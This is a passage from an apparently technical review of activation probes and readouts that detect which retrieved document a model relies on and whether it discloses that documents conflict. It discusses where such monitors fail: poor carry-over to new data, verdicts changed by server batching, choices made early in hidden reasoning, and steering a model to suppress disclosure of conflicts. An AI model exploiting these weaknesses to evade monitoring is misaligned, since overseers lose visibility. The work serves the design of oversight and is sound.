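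Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, avoid removal by splitting the activations themselves. At the start, each token's state consists only of its own embedding. As the state passes through the layers, DePass keeps a separate component $h_m$ for the contribution of each input token $m$. It holds the attention weights and neuron activations at their original values, so the components always add up to the original state. A projection therefore splits in the same way:

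$$h \cdot \hat{v} = \sum_m h_m \cdot \hat{v}$$

For example, if an answer's projection on the source-choice direction is 3.6, the tokens of Document 2 might contribute 2.6, those of Document 1 −0.2 and everything else 1.2. This split could show whether the readout draws mainly on the documents or on the words of the answer. The total is exact, but other splits are possible, because several tokens may activate the same neuron and Hong and colleagues had to choose a formula for dividing its output among them.

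One test of DePass used a direction that indicates false statements to find and mask misleading tokens in a prompt. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on factual completions rose from 10.2% to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that checks each token's own state. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, however, the earlier method worked better for two Qwen2 models. DePass would need to be adapted for Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers because its published form is designed for ordinary attention.

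Tracking every token separately takes a lot of memory. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens in a model of Qwen's width, the components at each layer would contain about 4.1 billion numbers. Grouping the tokens into Document 1, Document 2, the question and the response would reduce this to about 8 million, and these four groups are enough to identify the source.

### What activations could add

The readout may work better than text matching on paraphrased answers such as "in the mid-eighties". This is untested, and a language model judge could usually attribute such answers to the right document anyway.

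The readout could also warn earlier than a tool that checks the finished text, because the projection is available as soon as the model has written the date. In a response of several paragraphs, the system could pause at that point and ask the model to describe the disagreement before it continues. For a one-line answer, the time saved is negligible.

The readout's clearest advantage is that it takes little compute, with about a thousand multiplications per token and no second model call. But this saving disappears if the system needs a language model to detect the conflict. To avoid the extra call, the system would have to detect the conflict from activations too. The probes that Yang and colleagues trained for this had AUROCs above 0.85 for most types of conflict. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 produced normally distributed scores with the same spread for cases with and without a conflict,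 it would find only about 43% of conflicts at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the illustrative example, this would give 20 true flags and 45 false ones, for a precision of 31%.

A retrieval system can benefit from acting on a conflict probe's predictions. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) introduces ProbeRAG, which splits the retrieved text into single statements and passes each one through the model. A small neural network predicts from the model's activations whether the statement contradicts what the model learned in training. ProbeRAG marks the contradicting statements and fine-tunes the model to attend more to them.

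The probe's accuracy was 96.5% to 98.4% on the benchmark its training data came from and 79.6% to 88.8% on three others. More accurate probes led to better answers. Without a probe, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 61.7 on FaithEval. Its score was 60.3 with random labels in place of the probe's, 65.7 with a 56.4% accurate probe and 74.4 with an 86.7% accurate one.

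However, ProbeRAG can't supply the conflict signal for the three-part rule, because it checks one statement at a time against the model's memory and never compares two documents. It also trains the model to follow the context rather than report a disagreement. If a model had learned 1922, ProbeRAG might mark the statement giving 1985 as conflicting and make the model more likely to answer 1985.

### New questions and new model versions

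Assefa and Cho mention WikiContradict, a set of real contradictions from Wikipedia, but test their readout only on FaithEval. Evidence from 2026 on how well other probes carry over to new data is mixed:

- *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is reliable. They did well on data like their training data but largely failed on other tasks. Earlier studies had mostly tested them on closely related data, where they look more robust.
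- *Legible Failures* (2026) reports a better result for probes that detect when a model has mixed up facts in its prompt. Without retraining, they outperformed the model's own confidence in all six models when the test used new vocabulary, new filler text or more interfering facts. The average advantage was 0.100, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.136. It remained positive in five of the six models when two of these changes occurred together.
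- *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) identifies long prompts and conversations with several turns as settings where activation probes struggle.

The size of the change probably explains much of the difference, since new names in a familiar task are easier to handle than a new task. A fresh set of FaithEval questions would therefore be too easy a test of the source-choice readout. Anyone monitoring a medical search tool should test the readout on medical pages of the lengths the tool retrieves, including some that disagree only indirectly.

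A direction is fitted to one model's activations, so it may not work after the model changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to make probes portable by describing each state by its similarity to reference examples, called anchors. Anchors sometimes helped with new data even when the model stayed the same. In a transfer from one set of maths problems to another, the AUROC was 0.753 with anchors and 0.630 with an ordinary probe. The two types of probe performed about equally on a different task, and transfer between datasets of harmful prompts was not consistently reliable. For source choice, it may be simpler to refit the direction after each model update, since Qwen's needed only 235 labelled answers.

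The readout can also change without any update. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the number of requests a server processes together slightly alters a model's activations through rounding. This changed fewer than one in a thousand of the probes' verdicts on prompts. During generation, however, it sometimes changed which token the model chose, and the verdict then often changed with the text. A readout at the decision tokens could therefore flag a question on one run and not on the next. Total accuracy can hide such changes. If 20 answers gain a flag and 20 others lose one, the number of flags stays the same, so the study recommends comparing verdicts example by example.

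### More than two documents

A search that returns ten pages gives a conflict detector 45 pairs to compare. If each pair had a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 90%. The errors won't be fully independent, because pairs share pages, but the chance of a false alarm would still be much too high. Comparing the finished answer with each page, as ConflictScore does, requires ten checks. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%.

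This means the system can look for a conflict only after the answer is written, so it can't give an early warning. It also ignores disagreements between pages about matters the answer doesn't mention, as a user would usually want it to. The source readout would still have to be refitted for ten positions.

### Models that reason before they answer

Assefa and Cho turned off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model that reasons first may choose a document long before its visible answer begins. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, to find the point where its answer settles. The probability of the answer typically jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*.

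Gemma-4-26B often reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Later reasoning often included phrases suggesting doubt or checking, but it had little effect on the answer. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it.

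Probes detected the boundary from activations with varying success. On maths problems like those in their training data, they fired at the boundary or shortly after it in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's traces but only 62% of Gemma's. For Gemma, 16% of the alarms came too early and the probes missed 25% of the boundaries, though the detection rate on the other three datasets was 98% to 99%. Scalena and colleagues kept only problems where reasoning changed the outcome, all in maths, logic or multiple-choice science. A choice between two documents might need less deliberation and settle even sooner.

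The decision tokens in the visible answer may therefore only repeat a choice the model made much earlier, in its reasoning. Reading those tokens is enough to identify the source, but an early warning would require reading the reasoning too, probably with a new direction. Linear directions may also work less well there. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses activations from before a response to predict whether gpt-oss-20b will succeed. At the high reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network had 0.76.

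The disclosure check should still use only the visible response. A model may discuss both dates in its reasoning but answer only "1985", and a user who doesn't see the reasoning won't learn that the documents conflict.

### Closed models

Companies that offer models only through an interface usually don't give users the activations. The provider could run the monitor, but a customer or outside auditor would have to use one of the text-based tools or run a separate open model as an observer. Researchers have used observers to detect statements that a document doesn't support. The observer processes the document and the finished response in one pass, and a linear probe on its residual stream scores whether the document supports the response.

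A probe for unsupported statements would miss cases where a model silently adopts one document's claim, since Document 2 does support "1985". An observer model with a source-choice direction might do better. The auditor would give it the two documents and insert the closed model's answer as though the observer had written it. If the readout follows the text, which the prefilling test also checks, the observer should identify the source correctly. If the readout tracks the observer's own preference instead, it will sometimes indicate the wrong document. A readout that follows the text would therefore be more useful for monitoring other models, although it would be a poor predictor of a model's own choice.

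### Misuse

Assefa and Cho warn that someone could reverse the method and steer a model away from disclosing conflicts. They argue that defenders have the advantage, because readouts work as the model runs, while lasting suppression requires fine-tuning or constant steering, both of which leave traces. Only people who can inspect the model can see those traces, so users of a closed system would have to rely on the provider or test the system with documents they know conflict.
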